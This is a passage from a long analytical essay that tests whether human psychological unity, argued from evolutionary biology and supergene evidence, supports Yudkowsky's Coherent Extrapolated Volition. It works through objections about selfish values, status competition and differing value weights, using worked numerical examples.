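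Wilson and Buller also criticize the comparison with anatomy. In a 1992 paper, Tooby and Cosmides observed that a page of *Gray's Anatomy*, the medical textbook, describes people from all over the world, and they expected the same to hold for mental organs. Wilson replied that "uniformity at the coarsest scale does not imply uniformity at finer scales". Everyone's brain has two hemispheres, but it doesn't follow that everyone has the same specialized circuits. Buller adds that having two eyes and two hands is far older than humanity, so it is weak evidence about mechanisms that supposedly evolved in humans. The criticism is fair, but it weakens only the analogy, because the recombination argument applies at any scale at which a mechanism needs many indispensable genes.

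Buller's most far-reaching objection is that specialized brain circuits may not be adaptations. Genes direct an early, diffuse growth of cells and connections, and experience then prunes these into specialized circuits. Newborns, for example, attend to any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and only gradually become experts on faces. Buller compares this with the immune system, which evolved a way of making antibodies but did not evolve each antibody. He argues that the brain's adaptation is likewise the process that builds circuits. If so, recombination would give us reason to expect everyone to have the same capacity to learn and a few inborn biases, but not to end up with the same mental organs.

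The two sides are closer than they sound. Buller illustrates general-purpose learning with a girl who copies her elders both in picking peaches and in picking a husband, and learns different criteria for each. Tooby and Cosmides had discussed a similar case in 1990. If girls learn how women behave by watching their parents, something inborn must lead them to copy their mothers more than their fathers. So learning always depends on some inherited machinery, and the disagreement is over how much. The psychologist Gary Marcus, reviewing *Adapting Minds*, thought Buller had wrongly taken the brain's flexibility as evidence against inborn structure. Buller answered that he accepted inborn endowments and specialized circuits, and denied only that most of the circuits are adaptations. The amount of inherited machinery matters for CEV because the more of the mind experience builds, the more adults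 can differ in what they care about.

Other reviewers disagreed about how strong Buller's criticisms were. Downes (2007), in *Life After Evolutionary Psychology*, found them "carefully argued and devastating". In the symposium that Downes opened, the biologist Kevin Laland agreed with much of the analysis but thought the book unfair. He wrote that it had been reasonable in 1990 to suppose that little evolution could happen in 10,000 years, but that biologists had since measured much faster rates in wild populations. Much of the dispute concerned a proposed mental mechanism for detecting cheats, and the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *What about David Buller's book, Adapting Minds?* defends the evidence for it. The recombination argument does not depend on whether this mechanism exists, because it applies to any complex mechanisms people have.

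### Supergenes

The most direct challenge to the argument comes from species in which recombination fails to separate the genes. Neighbouring genes on a chromosome tend to stay together, and Tooby and Cosmides admitted in a footnote that a very few cooperating genes might be linked this way for a time. But they wrote that linkage between 20, 50 or more was "simply not observed" and not to be expected.

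A supergene is a block of linked genes that determines an animal's or plant's type. Supergenes often lie in a stretch of chromosome that has flipped end to end, which largely prevents it from exchanging genes with the unflipped version. *The fire ant social chromosome supergene variant Sb shows low diversity* (2017) recounts how breeding experiments first revealed supergenes for traits such as shell colour in snails and wing pattern in butterflies. Gene sequencing has since identified several that affect social behaviour.

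The ruff, a wading bird, has three types of male, which differ in size, plumage and courtship. A single supergene determines a male's type. The most common type, the Independents, makes up 80% to 95% of males, according to *A comparison of the association between large haplotype blocks under selection* (2019). *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* (2022) suggests why one version of the supergene has not replaced the others. In a captive flock, females with the version that makes males "Faeders", one of the rarer types, laid fewer and smaller eggs and lost more young than females without it. Faeder males probably make up for this by fathering more offspring than average, so the version neither takes over nor dies out.

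White-throated sparrows have either white or tan stripes on their heads, and the two types also differ in aggression and parental care. According to *The value of avian genomics to the conservation of wildlife*, the inversions responsible for these differences cover at least 98 million base pairs of DNA, more than 86% of the chromosome. *Genetic and Molecular Basis of Feather Diversity in Birds* (2018) reports that over 1,000 genes differ markedly between the two types. White-striped birds mostly mate with tan-striped ones, which helps preserve both types.

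In fire ants, a supergene controls whether a colony has one egg-laying queen or many and affects which queens the workers accept. Such supergenes have arisen at least five times among ants, according to *The Fire Ant Social Chromosome Exerts a Major Influence on Genome Regulation* (2025).

These animals show that sexual species can maintain complex inherited types without a universal set of genes, so the general claim that complex adaptations in a sexual species must be universal is false. The figure of 1,000 genes exaggerates the point somewhat. Once two versions of a chromosome stop exchanging genes, they accumulate differences unrelated to the birds' behaviour, and nobody knows how many of the 1,000 genes work together to make a white-striped sparrow. Supergenes also tend to degenerate, because selection works less well on genes that cannot recombine, as *Dynamic molecular evolution of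 a supergene with suppressed recombination in white-throated sparrows* (2022) explains.

Humans have at least one block of this kind, the Y chromosome. *Sexes Are Polymorphisms* (2026) describes how a series of inversions around SRY stopped most of the Y from recombining with the X, and compares this to the evolution of other supergenes. Tooby and Cosmides had set the Y chromosome aside as a switch, but it has also carried a linked set of genes, most of which have since decayed. Outside the sex chromosomes, their footnote still seems to hold for humans. People carry other inversions, including one on chromosome 17 that is common in Europeans, but nobody has shown that any of them produces a distinct type of person, the way the ruff's supergene produces distinct types of male.

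## 2004 to 2008: from a shared design to shared volitions

Tooby and Cosmides wanted to explain how people can differ while having one nature. They made no claim about what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky connected the two subjects two years before he proposed CEV, while defending an earlier plan that he called *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

Yudkowsky wanted the earlier plan to lead to the same good AI regardless of who built it. In a message of 17 June 2002 to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, he explained how this might work. The AI would first learn its programmers' moral judgements and then work backwards to their causes. He compared a moral judgement to a molecule that is specific to one person. Some of its atoms, however, are emotions that every human has, such as the pleasure of helping someone. An AI that found these atoms could base its morality on humanity instead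 of on a few programmers.

A subscriber asked what evidence there was for such shared characteristics. In his reply of 23 June, Yudkowsky recommended a 1992 essay by Tooby and Cosmides on why complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. So in 2002 he believed in these characteristics because of the genetic argument. That argument couldn't show that they combine into the same judgements in everyone, and he didn't think they always would. He had written in the earlier message that people may legitimately disagree about the value of life, truth and joy, which is why he had made freedom the central value.

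The reply also contains an imagined conversation in which an AI asks what to do if greater intelligence would make every human selfish. The programmer asks whether these humans would still disagree only because each person's goals refer to himself, the problem of indexical desires. If so, he tentatively advises the AI to respect all living humans equally. Still more tentatively, he advises it to defy the enhanced humans if they all conclude that future beings have no value. By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer thought programmers were entitled to overrule humanity in this way.

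### What the 2004 essay relied on

The genetic argument does not appear in the 2004 essay. Yudkowsky mentions "our shared emotional psychology" there while criticizing people who would give an AI ten commandments. A human who hears a commandment supplies the emotions that make sense of it, but an AI has none to supply. Humans also have hundreds of drives, so an AI that cared about only ten of them might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Here, shared psychology explains why people understand each other's moral talk, even when they disagree about whether safety matters more than liberty.

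Yudkowsky's main case for CEV rests on fairness and caution, and it doesn't depend on people coming to agree either. He wanted a plan that programmers would be content to see their opponents follow, and he tested it on imaginary al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice would stop an atheistic American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were building the AI. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, but they can tell him to extrapolate himself beyond his present errors and, in case he is still wrong, to include everybody else in the world. He would give them the same advice. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such careful projects would have anything left to fight over.

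Psychological unity therefore matters less to the case for choosing CEV than to what CEV would achieve. If people's extrapolated volitions agreed on almost nothing, the procedure would still be fair, but the AI would do almost nothing.

### Why disagreements might shrink

People often asked Yudkowsky how the procedure would force people's volitions to cohere. He replied that it would not force them to, but gave reasons to expect coherence. Some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, which knowing more would correct. Others come from poor solutions to problems, which people would improve by thinking faster. Some come from impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wished we were, and some from decisions that we would not want our volitions to include. He also guessed that volitions are more likely to converge on something when the need for it is more obvious.

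None of these reasons involves genes. They describe ways a disagreement can disappear, but not how many of the world's disagreements could disappear in those ways. Yudkowsky also states without qualification that knowing more increases coherence, which isn't always so. Suppose two villages quarrel over a dam because one wrongly believes that it will flood the whole valley. A survey would end the quarrel. But if both villages favour the dam, and the survey shows that it will flood one and irrigate the other, the new knowledge creates a disagreement.

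### Love and hatred in three groups

Yudkowsky gave one more reason, about the content of people's wishes. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up "like the photons in a laser" instead of cancelling out. He joked that love obeys Bose-Einstein statistics, which describe particles that can share the same state, and hatred obeys Fermi-Dirac statistics, which describe particles that cannot.

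A small example with three groups of equal size, A, B and C, shows when this works. All members love their own group. Each group adds +1 to the total for helping a group it loves, −1 for a group it hates, and 0 for a group it doesn't care about.

| Feelings between the groups | Total for helping A | Total for helping B | Total for helping C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B exist, and they hate each other | 0 | 0 | – |
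| All three hate one another | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A and B hate C, and nobody else hates anyone | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Everyone loves all three groups | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Yudkowsky says that hatred cancels out, which is true of two groups that hate each other, and all his examples are pairs of enemies. But if three groups all hate one another, each is hated by two others, so the total is against helping any of them. When two groups have a common enemy, their hatreds add up just as love does.

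CEV would not simply add up votes this way, because Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create, and C's members would object strongly to being harmed. That would probably protect C if it were a third of humanity. If C were a hundredth, its protection would have to come from the other groups giving up their hatred once they became the people they wished they were, as Fred gave up his plan to kill Steve. But if people would do that, the claim that hatreds cancel is unnecessary.

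Loving wishes can conflict too. If A's members believe that unbelievers go to hell, they may press their religion on B and C out of love. Knowing more might settle that dispute, because it is about a fact. It might not settle a dispute among people who all love everyone, if some think a good life must be free and others think it must be safe. Gandhi and King were also exceptional, and the argument works only if the extrapolated versions of ordinary people resemble them. That depends on how many people wish to be better than they are.

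### The doubts Yudkowsky admitted

Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most of humanity lacks that wish. He wrote that it "looks culturally universal" but called his own reasoning "worthless" because it rested only on intuition. He remarked that half of all people are below average and that their interviews seldom get into the history books. He didn't cite Brown's list of human universals, which might have seemed the natural evidence.

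The selfish bloc of 80% comes from this doubt. If only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice under extrapolation, that would still be enough to produce all the famous acts of kindness. The selfish 80% would not vote for their own misery, but they might pass a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. The rule would not harm them, and only the 20% who care about fairness would mind. This is a harder case than the feuding groups because the selfish people have no quarrel with one another, so their volitions cohere well enough to produce a horrible result.

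Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to switch off an extrapolation that was heading this way. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a failure they could start again with an idealized generic human, perhaps one nudged towards altruism, or with an imaginary civilization of people in the "99% niceness bracket". He would allow them about three attempts, since choosing among three outcomes gives them only about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. The fallback plans depend more on psychological unity than CEV itself does. A generic human can represent everyone only if people are much alike, whereas CEV extrapolates from everyone and so could reveal that they are not.

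Yudkowsky was also ready to accept the answer that humanity wants nothing coherent. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there is a single grand moral theory for everyone to discover. He expected people to settle moral questions by making decisions, and he did not suggest that their shared design had already determined those decisions.

### From alien minds to human morality

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, published on 24 June 2008, Yudkowsky used the recombination argument to make a point about nonhuman minds. People take joy and anger so much for granted that scriptwriters give them to machines, and an apparently emotionless AI in a film eventually loses its temper and shows the standard angry face. According to a 2012 LessWrong summary, the lesson is that we wrongly expect all minds to work like ours. Yudkowsky's post ends by calling humans "very nearly clones", but people who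 are nearly the same compared with evolution or an AI can still differ greatly from one another.

A commenter, Z. M. Davis, guessed that the post was meant to lead to a more or less objective morality for humans, but doubted that this would work, because what everyone has in common cannot settle a dispute between them. Yudkowsky replied that such a morality was "not what this is a dependency for".

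Five weeks later, in *The Meaning of Right* (29 July 2008), Yudkowsky did use it for something close to that. He argued that when a person calls something right, the word stands for an enormous calculation that the person cannot write down. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more, including the arguments that would change the person's mind. This idea draws on his earlier post *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), which explains why humans want so many things. Evolution selected only for reproduction, and it did so by building brains that enjoy sugar, music, learning, status and the company of their children, which people now want for their own sake. This explains where the calculation comes from, but it doesn't show that everyone's calculation gives the same answers, and a desire for status is unlikely to make people agree.

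In *The Meaning of Right* Yudkowsky denied that a moral argument could persuade every possible mind. An AI that wants only paperclips, for example, would not care. But he saw "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" between neurologically intact humans, and thought it reasonable to doubt that any present dispute was truly unresolvable. He called psychological unity, together with shared intuitions about symmetry and simplicity, the obvious reason for this hope. If three people find a pie, all three will think of giving each person a third. A psychopath might still demand the whole pie, and politics might then produce a settlement, but not an agreement about values.

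His next post, *Interpersonal Morality*, suggests why the idea of equal shares might be so common. Our ancestors argued in groups for hundreds of thousands of years or more. Someone who says only that he should get the whole pie will persuade nobody, because others can't adopt his demand as their own. Yudkowsky thinks evolution therefore gave people a liking for arguments in general terms. This is a plausible account of how people argue, but they can argue in general terms for conflicting principles, such as "equal shares" and "the finder keeps it".

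As evidence for unity, Yudkowsky invites readers in the same post to try a morality tale from a foreign culture. They will be able to tell what it is arguing for, he says, "even if you don't agree with it". This is evidence of shared understanding, though not necessarily of agreement. He also warns that we can infer little from today's disagreement about how much people would agree if they knew all the facts and had heard the best arguments. The truth might remove a disagreement, or it might expose an apparent agreement as an illusion. It is therefore hard to refute his hope by pointing to moral quarrels, but he also can't support it by pointing to existing agreement.

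### Bob, Sally and the hidden morality

On 10 August 2008 Yudkowsky replied to the philosopher Richard Chappell, who had objected, much as Stevenson did to Brandt, that Bob and Sally can't disagree about abortion if each means only their own norms by "wrong".

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky begins his answer by denying that Bob knows what his own norms forbid. He treats Bob's morality as a compact specification rather than a list of opinions, and Bob's considered judgements are what he would conclude if he worked through all its consequences. Yudkowsky compares this specification to a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer. One such machine has only six states and two symbols, yet the number of 1s it writes before stopping has 1,440 digits. A person could know every rule of the machine and still be wrong about its output, and Bob is in a worse position because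 he doesn't know the rules of his own morality.

Bob can go wrong in several ways. He may falsely believe that a fetus is aware of the outside world, in which case learning the truth would change only his instrumental values. He may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, in which case clearing up the confusion would change the general principles he professes and regards as terminal. His Christian upbringing may still affect his judgement even though he now rejects its influence. Or he may think that God's word determines what is right, and so adopt rules that he would drop if he knew there was no God.

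This goes further than the 2004 list of reasons for coherence because it explains how more knowledge could change what people say they value for its own sake. When two people profess different ultimate principles, at least one of them may have described their own values inaccurately.

Yudkowsky then imagines Bob and Sally as unrealistically sophisticated debaters. Each thinks that most humans would come to agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments, and Sally adds that her view isn't the result of being a psychopath. They admit that they may not mean quite the same thing by "wrong", since neither can inspect their own mind's specification of the word. But if the two meanings are close enough to give the same answer about abortion, at least one debater is mistaken. So they agree to treat it as one question until somebody proves otherwise. If their moralities do differ on abortion,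 they were both wrong to think they were disagreeing, and were only two systems pursuing different ends.

The dialogue describes well how people argue, and it offers a sensible policy for arguing, but its conclusion is conditional. Bob could misreport his morality and still have a different one from Sally's, and careful reflection might show each of them how different they are. The comparison with a Turing machine suggests a reason to worry, because changing a single rule in such a machine may make it stop almost at once or run for ever. Yudkowsky has Bob speak of meanings that are similar "up to the third decimal place", but similar specifications give similar answers only if small differences stay small as people work out the consequences. Psychological unity would make the specifications similar, but the answers could still differ.

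### The psychopath's pill

Yudkowsky thought it extreme to claim that you and another human have nothing to argue about. His example was psychopaths, who seem the most likely exceptions. He wrote that even psychopaths share your moral frame of reference if, when fully informed, they would choose to take a pill that made them stop being psychopaths. He said he would take such a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care about others was damaged, but he conceded that some psychopaths might refuse it whatever anyone told them.

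An earlier version of the pill appears in *The Meaning of Right*, where Yudkowsky wonders whether one could persuade a psychopath that becoming more human would make him happier. A psychopath who took the pill for that reason would not yet share anybody's morality, because he would be pursuing his own happiness and would come to care about others only as a result. The August version depends on what he would choose with full information and leaves open why.

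When commenters pressed him, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a damaged ability to care, not a missing one. He would take the pill because he values humanity and doesn't want to be alone in "some lonely unoccupied volume of mindspace", though he would put it off if the damage was tied to his ability to do his work. This explains his own choice well, but it relies on his already caring about other people. The pill is a hard case for the third extrapolation condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were". That condition brings a psychopath into agreement only if he already wishes to be different. One without that wish would remain outside the shared frame, yet CEV would still count his volition along with everyone else's.

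### Which differences would last

In the comments, Yudkowsky explicitly appealed to psychological unity and wrote that few people understand why biology requires it. He also thought that people overestimate how deep their differences go because they confuse disputes about means with disputes about ends, demonize their enemies and take their own culture too seriously. He suggested that Archimedes probably thought Syracuse differed from Rome in many important philosophical matters, and that hardly anyone can name one of those differences now. But Rome captured Syracuse, so people may have forgotten the differences because one side lost, not because the two sides thought the matter over and agreed.

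He then predicted that if humans do fall into distinct categories of values, the categories would follow sex, age and kinds of neurological damage, and not "Muslims vs. Christians!" This fits the genetic argument. The sexes are the one case in which he allowed two complex designs in a species, a child's mind is a stage in the growth of an adult's, and damage breaks a design that everyone else has. People learn a religion, so on this view they could also reason their way out of whatever it taught them to want.

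The prediction concerns people after extrapolation, so a survey that finds Muslims and Christians divided today doesn't refute it. It also concerns only categories, so people of the same design can still differ in degree, for example by having a quicker temper. Yudkowsky also did not predict complete agreement within a category. He said he did not assert that all humans "end up in the same moral frame of reference", only that people usually underestimate how alike they are. He added that he had designed CEV partly to answer what a programmer should do if we don't all want the same thing.

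Yudkowsky also limited his claim to what he called transpersonal values, the ones that a person would enforce on others. A taste for pepperoni pizza is not one of them, and for him neither is any view about being heterosexual or homosexual. He doubted that fully informed people would still regard a question such as abortion as a matter for enforcement if they found no reason that could move them all to one side. He thought it proper to fight personally for a value that would not persuade a supermajority of informed humanity, but wrong to build an AI that imposes it on everyone. He said that CEV expresses this principle.

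The limit makes the claim much easier to defend, but people also disagree about which values to enforce. Many want to enforce a view about homosexuality. Unless reflection changed their minds, an AI that did not intervene would disappoint them, as it would the critic of the Hopi children's game.

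## From 2008: whether the same machinery can want different things

Few of the people who argued with Yudkowsky online denied that humans share a basic design, but they doubted that it settles what people want. One commenter on his August 2008 post argued that everyone's extrapolated volition would be the same only if people were so altruistic that Alice's volition did not favour Alice over Bob, and so similar that any moral dispute between them came from a false belief about the physical world. The commenter found both conditions dubious, especially the first, and saw no reason why evolution would have made us that altruistic.

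Yudkowsky did not claim that everyone's volition would come out the same, so this is an objection to a stronger view than his. The two conditions are still worth distinguishing, because either can fail while the other holds. Two people who are alike in every respect can both want everything for themselves, and perfectly selfless people can still disagree about what makes a good world because they care about the same things to different degrees or have learned to care about different things.

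### One dose and two children

Suppose two children have the same deadly infection, the hospital has one dose of medicine left, and each child's parent wants it for their own child. Both parents follow the same rule, "save your own child", yet they want incompatible things. A 2010 comment under Yudkowsky's post explains in programming terms that two people's values can have identical source code containing a pointer to "self", which points to a different person in each case.

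Full information may end the conflict, for instance if a test shows that one child has a different illness, but usually it won't. Suppose the dose gives the first child a 90% chance of survival and the second a 60% chance, and either child will die without it. Suppose also that each parent cares about the other's child a fraction *w* as much as about their own. Knowing all this, the second parent will give up the dose only if 0.9*w* is greater than 0.6, so *w* must be above two thirds. If the children have equal chances, no parent with *w* below 1 will give it up. The wish to be a better person might raise *w*, but most parents don't regard a special love for their own child as a fault and wouldn't ask to lose it.

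Parents who each selfishly want the only dose for their own child can still agree on a general rule. Both would like there to be two doses, and so would every other parent. An AI powerful enough to carry out CEV could probably make a second dose, and volitions would then strongly agree on "medicine for every child". This is a good reply wherever the conflict comes from a shortage that someone can end.

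Where the shortage remains, people need a rule for sharing, and selfish people can agree on one if they choose it early enough. Before anyone falls ill, each parent knows only that their child is equally likely to be the better or the worse candidate for the last dose. If the hospital always treats the better candidate, each child has a 45% chance of surviving such a shortage. If it tosses a coin, the chance is 37.5%. Even parents who care only about their own child will choose the first rule. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls based theories of justice on choices people make without knowing what position they will hold.

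However, the agreement depended on ignorance, and extrapolating what the parents would want if they "knew more" removes that ignorance. Once the second parent learns that their child is the worse candidate, they prefer a coin toss, which gives the child a 30% chance, to the agreed rule, which gives none. A parent who values fairness or promise-keeping for its own sake might still stand by the rule, but then the agreement rests on that value rather than on matching selfishness. So the reply works best for decisions about a distant future in which nobody can yet tell who will gain.

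The 2010 commenter thought there were obvious ways to combine selfish values, such as giving each person's values equal weight. That would be fair, but each parent would rather have their own values count for more, so the rule comes from the designers and not from people's wishes.

The same conflict arises over whose volition the AI should follow. Another commenter could not see why anyone would sincerely want an AI to extrapolate humanity's volition instead of their own. If you care about other people, an AI that follows your volition will care about them as much as you do. "Follow my volition" is therefore an indexical desire that everybody could have. One reply was that researchers who each insisted on it could never work together, so humanity's volition is the next best option for all of them. This is a sensible reason to choose CEV, but it gives no reason to expect the volitions inside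 CEV to agree.

Selfish aims also reduce the number of things that everyone wants. If all parents cared only about their own children, each child would have about two devoted supporters, and the other eight billion people would be indifferent. An AI that acted only on broad, strong agreement could then help children only through measures that benefit very many of them at once. Yudkowsky mentioned in the thread that Michael Vassar, later president of the Singularity Institute, had tried to make him worry more about the selfish majority he had imagined in his own 2004 essay. A commenter called Jadagul said his highest goal was to make himself happy, which tended to involve making his friends happy too, since he was no sociopath. An extrapolated Jadagul would be a good friend but might not do much for strangers.

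Some selfish wishes look like principles. One comment in the thread gives the example of a man who argues against abortion because he wants his own offspring to be born. Another notes that men and women differ over prostitution and pornography, and suggests that people's personal roles influence their idea of what is right. If so, reflection could show that some moral opinions are really self-interest, which would reduce moral disagreement without reducing conflict.

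### Status

An AI can make more medicine, but it cannot raise everyone's position in a ranking. If ten people are ranked, their average position is 5.5 whatever the AI does, and anyone who moves up moves somebody else down. In 2010 a LessWrong contributor based a sweeping claim on this, that human values already differ about as much as any values could. The contributor had read two Hollywood memoirs and noticed two attitudes among the rich and famous. Some wanted a thing for its own qualities, like a collector who could enjoy his antique cars alone. Others had no opinion about how long a yacht should be and only wanted theirs to be the longest. An AI could in principle satisfy everyone of the first sort, but it could not satisfy everyone with "positional" wishes of the second sort.

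The contributor compared the two kinds of value to two infinite sums. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … resemble those of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, but the first sum grows without limit and the second never passes 2. Similarly, two human values may look alike but be as different as values can be for an AI that has to satisfy everybody. By this measure, a collector's wish has more in common with the wishes of an imaginary gas cloud near a distant star than with a social climber's, as long as everyone could have what the gas cloud wants.

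Several readers pointed out that memoirs by film people are poor evidence about humanity, though few would deny that some people want rank for its own sake. The sweeping claim fails because it compares values only by whether everyone can have what they want at once. A machine whose goal is to turn all matter into paperclips cannot share the world with anyone, so by this measure its values are close to a social climber's. But the climber, unlike the machine, also wants dinner, friends and a painless old age. Like the two parents, two rival climbers share a desire that they cannot both satisfy. The post is better evidence that shared desires can be incompatible than that human desires differ widely.

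Readers proposed several solutions. Some pointed out that people can choose different measures of status, so everyone can come first at something: one person at the piano, another at cooking, a third at growing roses. That would satisfy someone who wants respect for doing something well, but hardly someone who wants to matter more than everybody else. Others suggested that the AI could create artificial companions to fill the lower ranks. If the companions have no inner life, a person who "knew more" would know that he outranked only puppets. If they do have one, they will have wishes about their own rank as well.

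The AI might also give everyone the feeling of importance without the rank. The contributor had anticipated this and objected that rank is a relation between people, so an AI that attached the feeling to something else would replace the value instead of satisfying it. This seems right, since Fred wants the diamond and not the sensation of having one. But the contributor also assumed that a good AI must leave people's highest goals as they are. CEV does not require this, because it counts only the desires people would want counted. One reader replied along these lines that extrapolated people would understand that they cannot all be on top, so they would settle on some arrangement, which might include changing their own desires.

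That is the best answer to the post, but it depends on how the climbers themselves see climbing. Someone who is ashamed of envying his neighbours may be glad to lose the desire, but someone who enjoys high rank and thinks he deserves it will have no reason to give the desire up when he sees the same facts.

### The same drives at different strengths

Even if people set selfishness aside and judged only what would be good for everyone, two of them could have all the evolved drives that *Thou Art Godshatter* describes, but in different strengths. A commenter on Yudkowsky's August post thought people generally differ in this way, with similar terminal values that they rank differently, so that people from different cultures disagree about whether it is better to die with honour or live on in disgrace.

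We can make this precise with a simple model. Each policy has a score out of ten for how well it serves each drive, and each person has a weight for how strong each drive is in them. A policy's total for a person is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by that person's weight for the drive. Suppose a town has had many burglaries, and Ann and Ben both care about safety, freedom and fairness. Ann's weights are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for freedom and 0.2 for fairness. Ben's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

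| Policy | Safety | Freedom | Fairness | Ann's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curfew and cameras | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| No new measures | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Street lights and more patrols | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

If the town has only the first two policies to choose from, Ann wants the curfew and Ben opposes it. They agree about every score in the table, so neither is making a mistake of fact. If they "knew more", they could correct the scores but not the weights. That may still end the quarrel. If a trial showed that the curfew hardly reduced burglary and its safety score should be only 5, Ann's total for it would drop to 4.6 and she would side with Ben. Thinking longer may also help, because both prefer the street lights once somebody thinks of that option.

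The model also gives a reason not to worry much about small differences in weight. With the weight on fairness fixed at 0.2, a person prefers the curfew to doing nothing if their weight on safety is above about 0.436. Two people with safety weights of 0.43 and 0.44 therefore disagree, but each is almost indifferent between the two policies. People with nearly the same weights can disagree only when their preferences are weak, and CEV gives little force to weak preferences. Another commenter objected that tiny differences could add up to many lives if a powerful AI acted on them for billions of people. Large differences in weight are more serious, and only measurement can show how common they are.

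Shared drives guarantee agreement only when one option is better on some drives and worse on none. Ann, Ben and everyone else with the same drives will then prefer it, whatever their weights. But such options become rarer as the number of drives grows. If scores on different drives were unrelated, the chance that one of two policies beat the other on every drive would be one in four with three drives and one in 512 with ten. Yudkowsky thought that humans have hundreds. Real scores are related, though. Famine, for example, is bad for nearly everything people care about. So the model predicts wide agreement that the AI should prevent catastrophes, and much less agreement about which of several good futures it should prefer.

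Concern for the future is a similar setting, and the thread disputes it at length. One commenter asked whether it is better to save three lives today or four lives in fifty years. Someone who values a life 0.5% less for each year of delay counts the four later lives as worth about 3.1 present ones, and will wait. At 1% a year they are worth only about 2.4, so that person will act now. His opponent replied that people neglect the future mainly because they die, predict badly and have little influence over distant events. An AI with better foresight would not have these reasons. If they explain all the neglect, then knowledge and longer lives should remove the difference between people with different discount rates. The first commenter thought that some of the neglect was part of human values, in which case that part would remain.

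Larry D'Anna, who defended psychological unity in the thread, admitted that people have different amounts of empathy and compared this to differences in height. He hoped that reflection would overcome such differences, as evidence overcomes different starting guesses. Suppose one person thinks a claim 90% likely and another thinks it 10% likely. If both see evidence that is a thousand times more probable when the claim is true, the first becomes 99.99% confident and the second 99.1%. They converge because the claim is either true or false and the evidence bears on which. Ann's weight on safety isn't a guess about anything, so no observation makes it more or less probable. For the comparison with evidence to work, D'Anna would have to show that weights can also be correct or incorrect by some standard outside the person who has them.

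D'Anna's example of vengeance is better than his comparison. He wrote that people seem to be born liking to see their enemies suffer, yet have mostly come to agree that vengeance is wrong, including people from cultures that once revelled in it and people more inclined to it than others. People felt this drive to different degrees but could still agree, because they rejected it as a whole and didn't need to settle how strong it should be. But the agreement is narrower than he suggests, since many people who condemn private revenge still want courts to make criminals suffer as deserved punishment.

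Yudkowsky's defence, that his claim covers only the values people would enforce on others, does remove some differences from the dispute. The commenter Virge offered sexual orientation as evidence against psychological unity. He argued that a genome able to build both male and female minds will also build many in between, and that other mental traits may vary as widely among people who seem alike. He may well be right that no amount of information would change anyone's orientation. But a gay man and a straight man can both live as they wish, so this lasting difference alone does not give an AI a problem to solve.

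The defence doesn't help Ann and Ben. The town cannot have a curfew for Ann and none for Ben, and both of them are thinking of the whole town. Reflection might persuade them that neither is mistaken and that they have different weights. They might then stop accusing each other of error and start to bargain, which would be progress. But the result would be a compromise between two sets of values, and it would depend on how much each could offer or refuse.

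Some settings may even inherently put people in conflict. A commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* suspected that there are many personality types "playing games with each other", each of which does well only while it is rare. Under this theory, a person inclined to cheat does best among trusting people, so he would not want everyone to be like himself. He would also never choose for himself the conditions that his success requires others to live under.

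### The something maximizer

In the examples so far, people have the same drives but differ in whom the drives concern or how strong they are. Experience might also supply the goal itself. A commenter on Yudkowsky's August post illustrated this with a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as possible of whatever object somebody gives it. If one machine receives a paperclip and another, built to the same plan, receives a pencil, they want different things from then on.

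Every part of one machine has a counterpart in the other, so the two fully satisfy steps 1 and 2 of the argument from shared design. Neither has made an error of fact or reasoning, and telling them more will not make them want the same thing. The paperclip machine can learn that it would have wanted pencils if someone had handed it a pencil, but it has no reason to care, because knowledge is useful to it only for making paperclips.

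The commenter concluded that the extrapolated volition of a something maximizer "is not well-defined". That is true of the design, and of a machine that has not yet received its object. Once a machine has its paperclip, it wants something definite that its twin doesn't want. How far people resemble these machines remains unsettled. The commenter thought that human morality probably has some blank spaces that experience fills in, perhaps irrevocably.

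Babies are the closest human equivalent of a machine without an object. Another commenter asked what babies want, and whether they are complicated enough to want anything different if they knew more and thought faster. A baby probably has to grow up before it has opinions about honour or property, so the result of extrapolating its volition may depend on the upbringing assumed for it.

An exchange about steak suggests what a filled-in space might look like. One commenter didn't eat it because he thought cows might feel pain and fear death, and he asked whether facts about their brains could bring him and a meat-eater into agreement. A meat-eater replied that he accepted those facts but still thought eating steak was a good idea. He would eat creatures that could feel but not intelligent ones, and even among the first kind it depended on what he was used to. This is only his own account, and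 he may never have vividly imagined a slaughterhouse. But if he is right about himself, he is in the same position as Brandt's Hopi informants, who agreed with outsiders about the birds' pain but judged the game differently.

Unlike the machines, people have opinions about how they came by their values. Yudkowsky's Bob, for example, rejects the influence of his Christian upbringing. A man who finds that he despises a neighbouring people only because his parents did may be ashamed of it and stop. This supports the reply of a commenter named Steven, who expected cultural differences to "wash out" as people learned about other cultures they could have grown up in.

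Another commenter objected that a baby raised in a radically different culture would not have become the same person, so there are no other cultures in which *I* could have grown up. This matters less than it seems to, because people can learn from lives they could not have lived. The difficulty is that each person would judge the other lives by the values they already have. If a warrior and a monk both learn everything about each other's way of life, the warrior may still find the monk timid and the monk may still find the warrior cruel.

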